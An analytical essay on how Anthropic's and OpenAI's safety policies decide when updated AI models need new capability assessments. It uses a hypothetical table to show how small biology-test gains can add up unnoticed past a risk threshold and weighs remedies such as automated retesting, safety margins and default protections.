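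Anthropic replaced these triggers in 2026. Under the version of its policy effective from July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a new model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

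An analysis in a system card counts for this purpose, so each release can raise the baseline for the next one, and a series of small improvements might never require a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this risk, because Anthropic must discuss in each one whether its models have crossed the thresholds.

Anthropic relied on a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It concluded that the model did not advance "the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview, and that the risk of catastrophe remained low with existing protections. But Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two biological tests, one on designing DNA that suppliers' screening would miss and one on RNA sequences.

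A model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at one skill that matters, so a company should compare models skill by skill before it reuses a result. The two results illustrate this, though they may mean little in themselves. Anthropic later decided to drop the screening test because its automatic grading was unreliable.

### OpenAI's rule for updates

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to test any new or updated product with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on its safeguards already deals with the risk. The rule covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers an existing model if the company significantly changes how people can use it, for example by releasing the weights or adding major features. The provision on existing models is important because much of what was new in ChatGPT agent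 came from its tools.

The rule is looser for small changes. OpenAI must test incremental updates and distilled models, which learn from another model's output, if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In a footnote, the company adds that a model it has fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

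This reasoning is partly circular, because OpenAI may have to test an update's biological capabilities to discover that they have improved unexpectedly. General benchmarks can provide a warning, but they would miss a gain confined to biology. The framework also doesn't specify which earlier version to use when measuring the increase in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

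OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a check every six months for its most capable models under the EU's AI Act, when OpenAI decides whether to update its safety report on each one. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

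Comparing a model with the results in its last report should reveal small gains that have built up, if someone measures them. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model. Outsiders may also be unable to check the comparison. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies don't have to publish even a summary of the report for a model in the "similarly safe or safer" category.

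### How small gains add up

In a hypothetical example, a company sets its risk threshold at a score of 70% on a biology test. The test has 350 questions, as many as OpenAI's virology set. A model scores 60% in a full assessment, and the company then releases five updates, each scoring three percentage points higher than the last.

A score of 60% on a 350-question test has a margin of error of about five points in either direction. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about seven points, so chance could easily produce a three-point gain.

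| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over fully tested model | Top of the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tested model | 60% | – | – | 65% |
| Update 1 | 63% | 3 points | 3 points | 68% |
| Update 2 | 66% | 3 points | 6 points | 71% |
| Update 3 | 69% | 3 points | 9 points | 74% |
| Update 4 | 72% | 3 points | 12 points | 77% |
| Update 5 | 75% | 3 points | 15 points | 80% |

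If the company compares each version only with the one before, it never sees a gain larger than the margin of error. It concludes five times that nothing has changed and that the full assessment still holds, although by the fifth time the model is five points above the threshold.

Comparing each update with the fully tested model gives a warning at update 3, when the gain reaches nine points and the score is still just below 70%. The company could also compare each score with the 70% threshold. It would then get a warning at update 4 if it waited for the score to pass 70%, or at update 2 if it needed to rule out a true score of 70%, because the margin of error at update 2 extends to 71%.

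A test with fewer questions detects change later. With 108 questions, as in ProtocolQA, the margin of error for the difference between two scores is more than 12 points. Comparing each update with the fully tested model would then give no warning until update 5, after the model had passed the threshold.

Published margins of error can also be too narrow. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI warned that its method for calculating them captures how much a model's answers to the same questions vary between attempts, but not all the variation between questions. On a small test, this could make a company too confident that a model is below the threshold.

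The company in the example could learn more by looking at all six scores together, because five separate comparisons hide the steady rise. If the versions were equally capable and their scores differed only by chance, the scores would come out in rising order about once in 720 times. Real updates would be less regular, and some would lower the score, but an overall rise would still be easier to see in the whole series.

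OpenAI worried about this kind of build-up when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly guarded against it by comparing new models with the last fully assessed one. But nobody knows whether a 15-point gain on a biology test amounts to a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a company could release five monthly updates before the six-month limit applied.

### What the remedies cost

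The cheapest remedy is to run automated biology tests on every update and compare the results with both the last fully tested model and the threshold. The company needs a helpful-only version of each update and a way to deal with false alarms. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless updates will set off at least one.

Automated tests saturate and only indirectly measure how much a model helps a novice, so they are better for deciding when a fuller assessment is due than for replacing one.

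A second remedy is a safety margin, which means applying stricter protections before a model reaches the threshold. The margin must cover both test error and the improvement the company expects before its next full assessment. In the invented example, the margin would be 20 points, with five for error and 15 for improvement. The company would have to act at 50%, so even the original model would need the stricter protections.

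Such a margin would restrict some models that are safely below the threshold, and nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic's first policy included a fixed "6× buffer", but the company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine what size was needed.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic instead informally forecast how much a model's results would improve before the next round of tests through further training and better techniques. It also took into account that someone might steal or fine-tune the model in the following months. If a model was only just below the threshold, the company could limit further training until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. This was more flexible than a fixed buffer, but the margin would be too small if the company underestimated its own progress.

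The third remedy is to apply strict protections by default, as Anthropic and OpenAI had largely done for their main models by late 2026. A small gain in a model's biological capability then doesn't change which protections it needs against misuse by novices. This is the most dependable remedy for accumulated gains because it doesn't require the company to detect them.

It is also the most expensive. The protections use computing power, and Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees, which a small developer might find hard to afford. The protections also block some questions, and the company must check that they still work after each update. They do little for a model whose weights are public, so a company that plans to release the weights still needs to know what the model can do.

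The same problem also remains at the next threshold even when developers apply protections against novices by default, because assessments there depend on exercises with specialists, which are hard to repeat for every update.

In 2025, Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Retesting is therefore slowest when a small gain in capability is most likely to make an old result wrong. A company can delay the update or restrict access to it until the tests are finished, but it may lose customers either way.
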